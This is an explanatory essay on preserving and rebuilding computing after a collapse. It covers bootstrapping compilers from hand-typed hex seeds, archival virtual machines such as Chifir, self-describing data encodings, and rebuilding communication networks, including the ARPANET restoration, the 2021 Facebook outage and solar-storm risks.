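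| hex2 | 74 !loop_options_done | The marker can be a descriptive name |
| M0 | je %loop_options_done | The instruction has a name too |

Counting bytes matters in hex0 because adding one instruction makes every jump across it wrong until someone recalculates that jump.

M0 is an assembler, a program that translates named instructions into numbers. Jeremiah Orians, who started stage0, wrote a C compiler in assembly language because people had said for months that nobody could write a proper one. The PC version, cc_x86, handles just enough C to compile a better compiler called M2-Planet. M2-Planet compiles Mes, a program of about 5,000 lines of simple C that runs programs written in another language, Scheme. A C compiler written in Scheme and running on Mes then compiles TinyCC, a small compiler that handles most of modern C. The first TinyCC lacks fractions and very large whole numbers, so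 live-bootstrap recompiles it three times to add them.

TinyCC can compile GCC 4.0.4, which can build GCC 4.7.4, the last version written in C. That version also compiles C++, so it can build GCC 10.4, which can build GCC 13. Live-bootstrap's full list had reached 181 steps by late 2025, and its stage0-posix part has 29 numbered phases.

Many of the later steps exist because other tools also depend on themselves. Perl, a language that many programs need in order to be built, comes with files that Perl itself generated. Live-bootstrap builds seven versions of Perl in order, from 5.000 to 5.32.1, and eight versions of Python. An archive with only the newest version of each program would lack the older versions needed to build it, and the most valuable copy of GCC may be one from 2014 that hardly anyone now uses. Live-bootstrap excludes program-generated files for security, but an archive could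 include them so that survivors could skip some steps.

If someone typing code from paper gets one byte in a thousand wrong, a 357-byte seed has a 0.999^357, or 70%, chance of being correct, so a second or third attempt would probably succeed. A program of 150,000 characters would have about 150 errors at that rate. Because no proper checksum program is available until phase 15, the printout should include a check number for each line, such as the sum of its bytes, that a person can work out with a pencil.

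Typing time also limits how much of the chain is worth printing. One typist entering 1,000 lines a day would finish Mes in a working week but would need 55 years for the Linux kernel, which has more than 20 million lines and would fill over 300,000 pages. The printed code only has to get survivors to the point where the computer can read the rest from a disk or film.

### What the chain still assumes

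Live-bootstrap needs a PC, or a program imitating one, with 4 gigabytes of memory and a disk, preferably two. At start-up, the PC's firmware, its built-in software, loads a tiny program from the first disk. That program converts the hex0 listing of a small kernel, the core of an operating system, and runs the kernel. Since 2024 users have had to generate the tiny program from its own listing, as *Update Pythonless bootstrap instructions* (2024) records, but they can do that by hand.

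According to a developer in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), the public record of the movement's online chat, the small kernel can't use a disk or a network once it is running, can't reuse the memory taken up by deleted files, and can't return to one program until another has finished. But it runs long enough to build a better kernel called Fiwix, which then runs long enough to build Linux.

Somebody also has to put the source files on the disks beforehand, and Štikonas and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. If the second disk is missing, live-bootstrap downloads the remaining files from the internet. An archive that stored only the instructions and the first disk would leave survivors with a partly built system and no way to get the remaining files.

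In June 2026 a participant in Guix's chat argued that only the version for 32-bit PC processors could complete every step without an existing operating system. Support for other processors may be improving, since another programmer had reported in Guix's April logs that the steps as far as M2-Planet worked without an operating system on three other types. Other routes are faster but need more to be in place already. A new one, shpack, reaches GCC 4.7 in two and a half minutes on a computer that already runs Linux.

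All of this still depends on firmware. Developers compile most modern firmware with GCC, so a PC whose firmware has faded from its flash memory can't run the compiler needed to rebuild it. Orians proposes a solution in Guix's logs for May 2026. Survivors would type a 200-byte program into a simple 8-bit computer, use it to build up to an assembler, and then write firmware for an old-style PC in under 32 kilobytes. Another participant doubted that anyone could get from the 8-bit computer to a modern PC, because setting up a modern PC takes a huge amount of code. A third replied that most of that code detects which parts the owner has fitted, and that microcontrollers need hardly any of it. That seems right, and it makes the microcontroller a better place to start than the PC. As far as the discussion shows, nobody has carried out Orians's plan.

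Storage is a similar problem. One hobbyist has built a device with no processor that lets a person type hexadecimal digits directly into a memory chip. Orians knows of ways to save about 80 kilobytes on a cassette tape without software, but has found no storage above about 2 megabytes that works without a built-in program. A survivor who avoids all hidden software is therefore limited to roughly the capacity of a 1980s floppy disk.

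A rebuilt computer would have simpler firmware, because its makers would know exactly what was in it. But it could not get very far through live-bootstrap, which needs four gigabytes of memory. That is about 34 billion binary digits, and the first new chips would have at most a few thousand transistors each. Its makers would do better to stop after the assembler and write small programs, or to type in a compact system like Collapse OS. They would also have to rewrite every stage before M2-Planet for their own processor's instructions. The hex0 notation suits any machine that handles bytes of eight binary digits, but EDSAC, which used words of 17 binary digits, would have needed a different notation.

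### Reading files after their programs have gone

A working computer that can read a disk still has to turn the raw digits into something a person can understand. Gladney and Lorie (2003) try to solve this problem in *Trustworthy 100-Year Digital Objects*. Plain text needs only a table of which number stands for which letter, but a drawing from a chip-design program might be meaningless without that program, which would run only on a machine that no longer existed.

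A collapse would end the usual practice of converting files to newer formats, which Gladney and Lorie suggest could be necessary about every five years. The obvious alternative is to prepare a file once, on the assumption that nobody will maintain it, but David Rosenthal, an engineer who has long worked on digital preservation, objects to relying on this.

Raymond Lorie of IBM proposed storing each difficult file with a program that decodes it. An archivist would write the decoder for a virtual machine, a simple imaginary computer that is fully specified on paper and that any real computer can imitate. Lorie called his the Universal Virtual Computer. A reader in 2105 would write an emulator, a program that makes the computers of that time behave like the virtual machine, and use it to run the decoder and produce the picture or table. The same emulator would work for every file in the archive,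 so readers would not need to understand the original formats.

However, the specification runs to dozens of pages, and each page is another chance for a reader with nobody to ask to misunderstand something. In their 2015 paper *The Cuneiform Tablets of 2015*, Long Tien Nguyen and Alan Kay tried to reduce the description to one page. They intended their virtual machine, Chifir, to be "a fun afternoon hack", in a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing*.

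### How Chifir works

Chifir's memory is a row of 2,097,152 numbered words, each of 32 binary digits. Every instruction takes up four words: the first gives the operation, and the other three, A, B and C, are addresses in memory. *Designing an archival virtual machine* (Sitaker, 2016) lists all fifteen operations. In the table, M[A] means the contents of the word at address A, and PC is the program counter, which holds the address of the current instruction.

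| Number | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | PC ← M[A] |
| 2 | If M[B] = 0, PC ← M[A] |
| 3 | M[A] ← PC |
| 4 | M[A] ← M[B] |
| 5 | M[A] ← M[M[B]] |
| 6 | M[M[B]] ← M[A] |
| 7 to 11 | M[A] ← M[B] plus, minus, times, divided by, or remainder after division by, M[C] |
| 12 | M[A] ← 1 if M[B] < M[C], otherwise 0 |
| 13 | M[A] ← NOT (M[B] AND M[C]), digit by digit |
| 14 | Redraw the screen |
| 15 | Wait for a key and put its number in M[A] |

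A three-instruction loop that counts down from 3 shows how the machine carries these out. Before the loop starts, word 500 contains 3, word 501 contains 1, word 502 contains 112 and word 503 contains 100.

| Address | The four words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8, 500, 500, 501 | Take 1 from the count |
| 104 | 2, 502, 500, 0 | If the count is 0, go to 112 |
| 108 | 1, 503, 0, 0 | Go back to 100 |

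The program counter starts at 100, so the machine reads words 100 to 103. The 8 means subtract. The machine fetches the 3 from word 500 and the 1 from word 501, and puts the answer, 2, back in word 500. It then adds 4 to the program counter and reads the instruction at 104. The count in word 500 isn't 0 yet, so the machine goes on to the instruction at 108, which sends it back to 100. After the third subtraction the count is 0, and the machine leaves the loop.

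Nguyen and Kay imagined a disk with a label in ordinary English, followed by engraved digits that a reader could see through a microscope. The first 350,208 digits would form a 684-by-512-dot picture of the page that describes Chifir. The rest would be a program for Chifir that imitates the Xerox Alto, a 1970s computer, and runs its Smalltalk software.

### What happened when people built it

The programmer Kragen Javier Sitaker wrote the Chifir processor in 32 minutes and 70 lines of C. According to the notes in *chifir.c*, this version had no display and was untested. It has at least one bug, since the check for addresses beyond the end of memory lets the first such address through. According to *Bootstrapping instruction set* (Sitaker, 2018), the display took another 28 minutes and 40 lines. Sitaker's first test, a one-instruction program, exposed a mistake in the processor and also contained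 a mistake.

Sitaker lists eight faults in the design and considers any one of them fatal in a general-purpose archival machine, but accepts that Nguyen and Kay weren't trying to design one. The two most serious for survivors are the lack of test programs in the specification and its failure to define some results, such as those of dividing by zero or using an address outside memory. Survivors who were unsure about a rule couldn't check it by comparing two working machines, as people can today.

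The other faults are mostly practical. Each instruction takes 128 binary digits, which wastes space on an engraved disk. The machine is slow, can't do anything while it waits for a key, and has no access to storage. It has no clock or other way to interrupt a program stuck in a loop. The description also doesn't say how to arrange the digits in a computer file. Sitaker thinks a specification could be about three times as complex and still take only an afternoon to implement, which leaves room for test programs. Sitaker does prefer Chifir to Lorie's Universal Virtual Computer in one respect, because Chifir sets definite limits on the size of its numbers and memory. Without such limits, a program might work on the archivist's version of Lorie's machine and fail on the reader's.

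For years, Chifir had little software to run. Contributors to *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing* could not find the Smalltalk program, and one pointed out that Chifir has no mouse, which Smalltalk needed. In 2026 a hobbyist published Cuneiforth, a version of the language Forth for Chifir, as a public puzzle. Players got only the disk's contents and the text of its label.

People did solve it. The dated changes to one player's program show that the player had decoded the description by 9:08 on a May evening, and had a processor by 11:43 and a working keyboard before one in the morning. link2xt, in *Implementing Cuneiforth VM with Sixel graphics in Zig 0.16.0*, also got the system running, but had to guess several things. The label did not give the order of the bits in each byte. The Enter and Backspace keys sent different numbers from those Cuneiforth required. The description didn't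 specify what happens when a result is too large for a word. It also had the program counter advancing by 4 after every instruction except 1 and 2, but instruction 2 has to advance too when the count isn't 0. Taken literally, the description would leave the countdown loop stuck at address 104 for ever.

An experienced programmer resolves such errors in minutes by working out what the machine was meant to do. These players also had modern computers and programming languages, and knew roughly what an emulator was. Their success shows that a one-page description can work for people like them, but survivors would face a much harder test. Chifir also needs 8 megabytes of memory, so it would run on salvaged machines but not on the first rebuilt ones.

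Cuneiforth's program is 172,996 bytes long, which would take about 115 pages to print in hexadecimal at 3,000 digits a page. Sitaker's processor, compiled for a PC, came to about 2.3 kilobytes, or less than two pages. An archive could print a complete working system, with an editor and built-in help, in a slim paperback.

Virtual machines are worth the effort for software, such as a program for designing circuits. They are mostly unnecessary for text and plain pictures, and Gladney and Lorie themselves say that well-known standards may be enough for simple data. Saving the drawings as simple images removes most of the need for decoders.

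### Data that shows what it is

A self-describing encoding includes clues to the data's meaning in the data itself. The picture at the start of the Cuneiforth disk is a simple example, because anyone who lays out the digits in rows of the right length will see writing. The label gives that length, but it could be lost. The senders of the 1974 Arecibo radio message avoided this problem by using 1,679 digits, which form a rectangle only as 23 by 73. A picture of 683 by 509 dots would have the same property, since those numbers are also prime.

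Ruderman (2011), in *A self-rendering digital image encoding*, describes a way to store a photograph so that its digits look like the photograph. With four binary digits per dot there are 16 shades. Ordinary binary writes shade 7 as 0111 and shade 8 as 1000, so if 1 is white and 0 is black, the brighter shade looks darker. Ruderman reassigns the codes so that the number of 1s never falls as the shade gets brighter:

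| Shade | Codes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 |
| 1 to 4 | The four codes with one 1 |
| 5 to 10 | The six codes with two 1s |
| 11 to 14 | The four codes with three 1s |
| 15 | 1111 |

The engraver writes each code as a two-by-two square in the dot's place in the picture. From a distance the eye blends the squares into a rough picture, while a computer can recover every shade exactly. The reader needs a key to tell which of the six middle codes is shade 5 and which is shade 6, so Ruderman suggests engraving all the codes beside the picture, from darkest to brightest. The blended picture has low contrast, and the file can't be compressed without spoiling the effect. The method also doesn't help with programs, because their digits don't form a picture.

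### The guide at the head of the reel

A single strip of film can hold both readable text and encoded files. The first frames are pages of ordinary writing, small enough to need a lens, and the later ones are dense patterns of black and white squares. The written pages are a guide to decoding the squares, and GitHub's Arctic archive of source code uses guides of this kind. The guide has to explain which way up to hold a frame, how large the squares are, which colour is 1, and in what order to read them. It also needs a table matching binary codes to characters and a rule for where each file begins and ends.

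A worked example would prevent most of the trouble that link2xt had. The guide could show an enlarged row of eight squares, 01000001, and explain that the second place from the left is worth 64 and the last is worth 1, so the row is 65, the letter A. The first data frame should contain a text also printed in the guide, so that readers could decode it and see at once whether they had the order right. Gladney and Lorie make a similar point about the Rosetta Stone, which scholars could decipher because it repeats one text in several scripts.

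One wrong digit can stop a program, whereas a wrong letter in a paragraph does little harm. Modern archives use error-correcting codes, which add extra digits that let a computer work out the damaged ones. But decoding them takes a program, and the mathematics would fill many pages. For the first program on the reel, three plain copies and a majority vote on each digit would be enough. If one digit in 10,000 is unreadable or wrong, a single copy of Cuneiforth, which has about 1.38 million digits, would contain around 138 errors. A vote among three copies fails only where two of them are wrong in the same place. The probability of that is about 3 × (1/10,000)^2 per digit, so the expected number of errors falls to about 0.04. This assumes that the damage is independent, so the copies should be on separate frames, where one scratch won't cross all three.

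Survivors might have no camera to connect to a computer. Someone reading Cuneiforth by eye at one square a second would need 48 eight-hour days. If the film showed hexadecimal digits instead, a typist entering two a second could finish in six days. A contributor to *Virtual Machines and One Page Computing* suggests using hexadecimal digits in the simple straight-line shapes of a pocket calculator display, so that a crude machine could read them too. The first program on a reel should be in this form, and its job should be to read all the other frames.

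### What people must be able to read without a computer

The human-readable part of an archive must contain everything a reader needs to open the first file, starting with the decoding guide and a description of the device that reads the disk or film. For each common processor, it must also include a table of instructions, the wiring for entering a program by hand, and a commented listing of hex0 with a check number on every line. For a rebuilt computer, it must add full circuit diagrams, since nobody could write a first program for a machine without knowing its instructions.

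The printed listings should continue through the assembler to a small C compiler or a Forth, and end with a program that reads the archive's own storage. The C compiler M2-Planet and the stages needed to build it would probably take a few hundred pages. A virtual machine description would add perhaps eight pages, including test programs and their correct results.

The instructions for the chemistry and machining should also be printed. GCC and its older versions, Linux, the circuit-design programs, the large libraries and the high-resolution drawings can be digital. An archivist should keep ready-to-run programs alongside their source code, so that survivors with a working PC can copy a compiler in a minute without using the printed listings.

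## Rebuilding a network: links, protocols and shared registries

Survivors with a printed archive might get one computer working in each of two towns and still be unable to send a message between them. The ARPANET, the American research network of 1969 from which the internet grew, is a useful guide to what they would lack, because it was small and its builders documented it well. Walden's *Looking back at the ARPANET effort, 34 years later* lists its parts as small computers that passed messages along, leased telephone circuits between them, the "host" computers that people used, and protocols. The network also needed registries, which are shared lists of who had which name and address. Registries are awkward to archive because they change all the time, whereas a wire or a protocol can stay the same for decades.

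### Links

A telegraph is the easiest link to build. Pressing a key connects a battery to a long wire, and the current works an electromagnet at the far end and returns through the ground. The wire can be iron, strung on poles with glass or pottery insulators. On a long line the current gets too weak, so builders add relays that each repeat the signal using their own battery. The record should include the thickness of the wire, the winding of the electromagnets, a recipe for batteries and a printed code table.

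A telephone line is a pair of copper wires that carries the frequencies of speech, from about 300 to 3,400 hertz (cycles per second). It distorts the abrupt voltage steps that a computer produces, so a modem turns them into tones. This is a form of modulation, or varying a wave to carry a message. One common modem sends 1,200 bits (binary digits) a second, using a tone of 1,200 hertz for a 1 and 2,200 hertz for a 0. The receiver needs only a filter tuned to each tone. Faster modems also vary the height and timing of the wave, so each change carries several bits. A record should start with the two-tone design and give the values of every coil and capacitor.

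Shortwave radio can cross an ocean because electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere bend it back to the ground. A transmitter needs valves or transistors, a tuned coil and capacitor, a quartz crystal to hold the frequency steady, and a long wire as an antenna. The best frequency changes with the hour and the season, so operators also need a printed timetable of frequencies. Packet radio, which links computers, mostly uses higher frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines. Two antennas on 30-metre masts can reach each other over about 45 kilometres of flat ground. Amateurs often use the same two tones as the telephone modem, so one page of the archive could cover both.

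Optical fibre is much harder to make. Good fibre is so clear that 1% of the light is left after 100 kilometres, and its lasers are made from crystals of elements such as indium, gallium and arsenic. Undersea cables also need repeaters to boost the light, spaced every 50 to 150 kilometres according to ISPreview, and a conductor to power them. Survivors could still salvage fibre already in the ground, but they would need route maps, a list of which transmitters work with which receivers, and instructions for joining broken ends.

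| Link | Typical speed | Time to send one megabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, by hand | 2 characters a second | 5.8 days |
| Shortwave data | 300 bits a second | 7.4 hours |
| Telephone modem or packet radio | 1,200 bits a second | 1.9 hours |
| ARPANET circuit | 50,000 bits a second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Modern fibre | 1 billion bits a second | 0.008 seconds |

A megabyte is 8 million bits, or about 330 pages of plain text. The code of Dusk OS, an operating system designed for use after a collapse, would take 1.7 hours to send by telephone modem, not counting the time spent sending addresses and resending data.

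In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon found the highest speed at which a noisy link can carry messages with as few errors as the user likes:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,100 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of 3,100 × log2(1,001), or about 31,000 bits per second. The ARPANET's circuits ran faster than that, so the telephone company had to supply circuits with a wider range of frequencies. On a poor shortwave channel 3,000 hertz wide, where the signal is three times as strong as the noise, the limit is 6,000 bits per second.

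The formula would save survivors from wasting effort, though it doesn't show how to build a modem. Doubling the transmitter's power on the telephone line raises the line's capacity by only 10%, while doubling the range of frequencies raises it by about 80%, even allowing for the extra noise. The two-tone modem uses 4% of the capacity, so survivors could improve it a great deal before they needed to string more wire.

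### Catching errors

Noise turns some 1s into 0s and some 0s into 1s. The simplest protection is a check number, which the sender calculates from the message and sends with it. The receiver calculates the number again and asks for a repeat if the two differ. A Hamming code, which Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published in 1950, can also find the wrong digit, and the smallest one is simple enough to work out with a pencil.

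To send 1011, the sender numbers seven places and writes the four digits in places 3, 5, 6 and 7. Places 1, 2 and 4 hold check digits, which the sender chooses so that each group in the table has an even number of 1s. The result is 0110011. Suppose noise changes the digit in place 6, so that 0110001 arrives.

| Places in the group | Digits sent | Digits received | Even number of 1s received? |
|---|---|---|---|
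| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | No |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No |

The receiver adds the places of the check digits for the groups that failed. Here 2 + 4 = 6, so the digit in place 6 is wrong. The method corrects any single error in the seven digits. It cannot correct two errors, because the sum then gives the place of a digit that was right.

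Whether to resend damaged messages or correct them depends on the link. If one bit in 100,000 is wrong, 99% of 1,000-bit messages arrive intact, and resending the rest adds only about 1% to the traffic. If one bit in 1,000 is wrong, only 37% arrive intact, and the average message needs 2.7 attempts. The Hamming code makes every message 75% longer, but about 99.5% of them would get through the first time. These figures assume scattered errors. A fading radio signal can lose hundreds of bits in a row, so engineers shuffle the bits before sending them, which spreads the errors across many of the code's seven-bit groups.

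### One message across three towns

Suppose a doctor in town A wants to send a page of 3,000 characters to a hospital in town C, and the only route is through town B. The computer at A cuts the page into 24 packets of 1,000 bits. It adds a header to the front of each packet with the addresses of C and A, the packet's number and a check number.

1. A has a routing table, which gives the next stop for every destination. The entry for C is B, so A sends packet 1 to B and keeps a copy.
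2. B recalculates the check number. If it is right, B stores the packet and returns an acknowledgement, a short message that confirms arrival, and A deletes its copy. If no acknowledgement comes within a few seconds, A sends the packet again.
3. B's own table shows a direct link to C. B forwards packet 1 in the same way while packet 2 is arriving from A.
4. C puts the packets in order and throws away duplicates, which occur when an acknowledgement goes missing. It then sends A an acknowledgement for the whole page.

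At 1,200 bits a second, ignoring headers, sending the page whole would take 20 seconds on each link, or 40 seconds in total. Sending it in packets takes about 21 seconds, because both links can send at the same time.

People can write the routing tables for three towns by hand, but in a larger network the nodes (the computers that pass messages on) can build their own. Each node regularly sends its neighbours a list of its distances to every destination, and each picks the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance. This method can fail badly. If A reaches C through B and the link from B to C breaks, B may still have A's report that C is two steps away. B then sends packets for C to A, A sends them back, and both keep raising their estimates of the distance to C. A record should therefore set a maximum distance that means "unreachable".

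The ARPANET's engineers changed their routing method more than once as the network grew. According to Walden's *The Arpanet IMP Program*, the final method is still used on the internet, in a protocol called OSPF. Every node has a map of all the links and works out its own shortest paths. This takes more memory and a longer program, so a region with a dozen nodes would do better with the simpler method and its warning.

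Walden also quotes a 1972 paper on a fault called reassembly lockup. Under heavy traffic, packets could reach a node faster than it could deliver them to its host. Parts of unfinished messages then filled the node's memory, leaving no room for the missing pieces, and the node could deliver nothing. The fix was to reserve memory before sending a long message. Survivors with only the packet format would probably build a network that worked in tests but locked up once people relied on it, so an archive should include the list of faults along with the final design.

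Rebuilders also have to choose whether routers, the small computers that pass packets on, or host computers should check, resend and reorder packets. In the ARPANET, the routers did this. Haverty (2026), in *History from 1960s to 2025 (ARPANET to TCP)*, explains that the internet's main protocol, TCP, moved those jobs to the hosts. The argument for separate routers had been that hosts were expensive and their owners didn't want to use processing time on the network, and that one organisation could maintain a uniform set of routers more easily. Both reasons would apply again in a region with a few valuable, mismatched computers. The ARPANET's router had 32 kilobytes of memory, half of what a salvaged Z80 processor can address.

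### Links that work for an hour a day

An ordinary internet connection needs every link on the path to be up at the same time. If each of five links worked for a randomly timed tenth of the day, all five would be up together for less than a second a day (0.1^5 of the time). A store-and-forward system avoids this problem because each node keeps the complete message until the next link opens, for days if necessary. With one contact a day on each link, the message would arrive within five days.

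Two old systems worked this way over ordinary telephone lines. UUCP, which Mike Lesk wrote at Bell Labs in the 1970s, let Unix computers ring each other, often at night when calls were cheap, and swap the files waiting in their queues. FidoNet, which Tom Jennings started in 1984, did the same for hobbyists' home computers at an agreed hour. Its members received a regularly updated list of every node and its telephone number, so each had a full copy of the registry. One hour a night at 1,200 bits a second carries 540 kilobytes, or 180 pages, which is enough for a town's letters, weather reports and orders for spare parts.

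Store-and-forward also works without wires. A rider who takes a day to deliver a memory card holding the 103-gigabyte copy of Wikipedia moves data at an average of 9.5 million bits a second. The telephone modem would need nearly 22 years to send the same copy. Early in a recovery, a postal service with a good filing system might be the best network for large files, and the wires could carry short, urgent messages.

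### The RFC series

Most of the internet's protocols are already written down in the RFCs (Requests for Comments), a numbered series of specifications and policies that goes back to the first work on host protocols in 1969. Cloudflare's *Fifty Years Ago* describes that early work. The numbering had passed 9,700 by early 2025. If the documents average 25 pages, the series would fill some 240,000 printed pages, but survivors would need very little of it. The five original documents on addresses, error reports, reliable delivery and names (RFCs 791, 792, 793, 1034 and 1035) total under 300 pages.

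For most of its history, the RFC series was plain text, with no pictures beyond what a typewriter could draw. Plain text is probably the best format for rebuilding, because it loses almost nothing on paper and any computer with a table of letters can display it. *Digital Preservation Considerations for the RFC Series* (Flanagan, 2017; RFC 8153) set out a policy for replacing the plain-text master copy with XML, a more complex format, stored inside a type of PDF file intended for archives. It also recommended that the editors keep at least two programs that can open the files, place copies with partner archives, and check every two years that everything is still readable.

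The same policy ended the practice of printing each new RFC on office paper. Flanagan argued that paper loses the links and hidden data in the new files, and that copies on several computers protect them better. That is sensible for a society with computers, but even there, people had to retype nearly 800 RFCs from printed copies after a failed move between servers with poor backups. A recovery archive should print the few hundred pages that matter and not depend on the rest.

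The RFC series does not contain everything needed to rebuild a network. Flanagan says the editors are not responsible for outside documents, even those an RFC requires readers to follow. Other bodies publish the standards for Ethernet cables, radio channels and fibre connectors, often for a fee, so someone with only the RFCs could write a working program but not know which pins of a plug to connect. Some RFCs give general advice to operators, but none contains a particular company's wiring lists, passwords or settings.

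Registries are another gap. The series once printed the numbers that identify each protocol and service, but an online database replaced those lists in 2002. Records of computer names have survived less well. Brinkhoff, a programmer who helps to reconstruct the ARPANET, has asked other enthusiasts for copies of its host tables from 1975 to 1981, which listed every computer's name and address. Each table was out of date within weeks, so few people had a reason to keep one. An archive could print a dated copy of its region's registries every year, which would be far better than having no copy, even though it would be out of date.

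### A router program recovered from paper

Walden's account of the ARPANET's router program provides the best available test of whether people can restore network software from paper. The program ran on the Interface Message Processor (IMP), a refrigerator-sized Honeywell 516 computer that the contractor Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) had modified. By 2002 nobody knew of a surviving computer file, but a faded printout from September 1973 did survive. A former member of the team found it while clearing out a basement.

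Ordinary text-recognition software could not read a scan of the listing. The restorers hired someone to retype the whole listing, then one person read it aloud while another followed the scan. This caught about 40 errors. One of the restorers found ten more, such as a letter O in place of a zero, by trying to understand the code. Meanwhile, the programmer James Markevitch ran the scan through recognition software written for old printouts. The original assembler was lost, so he also had to work out how it behaved and write a new version.

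The listing made this possible because it showed each instruction beside the number it became. When Markevitch's assembler produced a different number, either the text or the assembler was wrong. Markevitch kept correcting both until the output matched the listing. Comparing the retyped copy with this corrected version exposed only about three more errors. This method can't catch errors in comments, which produce no numbers. An archive that prints programs should print both the instructions and their numbers.

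The main gap was in the hardware documentation. BBN had added its own clock, modem connections, host connections and other devices to the Honeywell machine. The listing showed the commands for these devices but didn't fully explain them. The restorers listed the commands and guessed their meaning from manuals and BBN's original proposal. Former BBN engineers later found more documents, but the restorers could settle some points only by stepping through the code. Timing caused even more trouble, because the program measures how long each message takes and declares a line broken if its speed is even slightly off. Robert Armstrong, who built the imitation hardware, expected the work to take two weeks, but it took nearly two months.

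On 5 July 2013 the program ran on five simulated routers, connected like the ARPANET of early 1970. They passed packets to one another and could reload the program from a neighbour, as the originals could. Vermeulen (2026), in *Arpanet Reconstruction Project*, reports a simulation of the May 1973 layout, in which 35 routers run the 1973 program and visitors can log in to four host systems. The hosts have been harder to reconstruct. The network code for Multics, an important system, is missing, and Brinkhoff (2026), in *Join me, together we can rule the ARPANET*, writes that the code for a Unix machine at Illinois has gaps.

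Haverty (2025), in *History from 1960s to 2025*, calls the old code the most accurate documentation of early networking. It is more reliable than memories, but code can't describe the machine it runs on, so a rebuilder would also need circuit diagrams and a timing chart for every device. The restorers also had fast modern computers and could question people who had worked on the original forty years earlier.

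### Restarting a network that has stopped

A network can be hard to restart even when no equipment has broken. On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services were unreachable for about five and a half hours. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to a routine maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity on its backbone, the network between its data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres, and a fault in the program that should have blocked it let it through.

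The failure then spread through two systems that most of the internet depends on. The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as facebook.com into numeric addresses. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Facebook had set its DNS servers to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they lost contact with the data centres, because that usually means a local fault. This time all the servers lost contact at once, so they withdrew all their announcements. The DNS servers were still running, but other networks no longer had a route to them.

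Facebook's engineers couldn't connect remotely because both normal and emergency access were down, and many of their diagnostic tools didn't work without DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. Meanwhile, apps and users kept retrying. Martinho and Strickx report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that Cloudflare's DNS service received 30 times the usual number of queries. Facebook restored its services gradually because a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes and a jump of tens of megawatts in power use. The company credits earlier drills for the smooth recovery.

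All this happened to a rich company with electricity, staff and a working internet around it. After a general failure, clocks and security certificates would cause trouble too. A certificate is a signed file that lets a computer check a server's identity between two fixed dates. A computer whose clock battery has died may start up with a date years in the past and reject every certificate as not yet valid. It normally corrects its clock by contacting a time server, which requires a working network route and usually a name lookup. Industry rules have limited new certificates for public websites to 200 days since March 2026, so nearly all of them would have expired a year or so after a collapse.

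Each of these loops has a simple way out if someone has prepared it on paper.

| Part | What it normally depends on | What to keep on site |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and routes | Neighbouring networks, remote access | Map of the links, address list, routes to type in by hand, passwords for direct access |
| Names | Routes to the DNS servers | Printed list of essential names and addresses |
| Clocks | Routes and names | Instructions for setting the date by hand |
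| Certificates | Correct clocks, names, a working issuer | A local master certificate, with its secret key in a safe |

Operators would work through the table from top to bottom, then switch on services a few at a time. Setting the clocks by hand is fairly easy, because checking certificates only requires roughly the right date.

All of this depends on electricity. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost their whole grid. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, point out that power took 16 hours to return in Spain, while the industry standard is for data centres to store only 12 hours of fuel. A site with the minimum fuel and no delivery would have shut down four hours before power returned. Data centres stayed up on backup power, but traffic at four large internet exchanges, the buildings where networks swap traffic, fell by 33 to 70%.

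Shreedhar and colleagues also mapped which substations probably supply 552 such buildings in Europe. In their simulation, losing the most central 5% of substations directly cut off 0.1% of the exchanges' sites. Once the grid broke into separate islands, the loss rose to between 9 and 52%, depending on how many islands could run on their own. Traffic from a failed site mostly moved to nearby ones, which often share its grid, and two exchanges may share a building. An operator's restart file should therefore name the substation, the fuel supplier and a backup site on a different grid.

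Power grids, in turn, increasingly rely on the internet for monitoring and communication, as Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) note in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. Engineers restarting a grid have to coordinate power stations and substations that are far apart. If they do this over the public network, the grid and the network each need the other to be running first. A few radios with their own batteries would let the engineers coordinate without the network.

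### Solar storms

A solar storm could black out a continent and damage its communications at the same time. The sun throws out a cloud of charged particles, and if the cloud hits the Earth, it disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long conductors. The storm of 1859 gave telegraph operators electric shocks and started fires. A weaker storm in 1989 brought down Quebec's grid. According to *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023), seven separate failures within 57 seconds triggered that collapse. Anyone who rebuilds a telegraph will need instructions on when to disconnect the line.

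Researchers disagree about how vulnerable undersea cables are to solar storms. In *Solar Superstorms*, Abdu Jyothi (2021) warned of internet outages lasting months and judged undersea cables to be at greater risk than those on land, because their repeaters draw power through a copper conductor thousands of kilometres long. In *Solar storms and submarine internet cables*, Castellanos, Conroy and colleagues at Google (2022) tested this by comparing a month of voltage records from four ocean cables with magnetic measurements near the cables' ends. The voltage rose almost in proportion to the magnetic disturbance and did not depend on the cable's length, apparently because seawater shields the deep sections.

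Castellanos and colleagues estimate that a storm like the one in 1859 would add just under 1,000 volts, while a typical Atlantic cable has about 6,000 volts to spare. The largest measurement they use is roughly 300 volts, recorded on an Atlantic cable in 1989. The estimate is only about three times that, which makes it fairly convincing, provided the stations at the ends still have electricity. If it is wrong, the damage would last, because a new cable takes two to three years to build. They conclude that the main danger to the internet is the loss of power on land. UC Irvine's *Wired* (2021), a notice about Abdu Jyothi's work, raises the possibility that internet outages would continue even where power came back within days.

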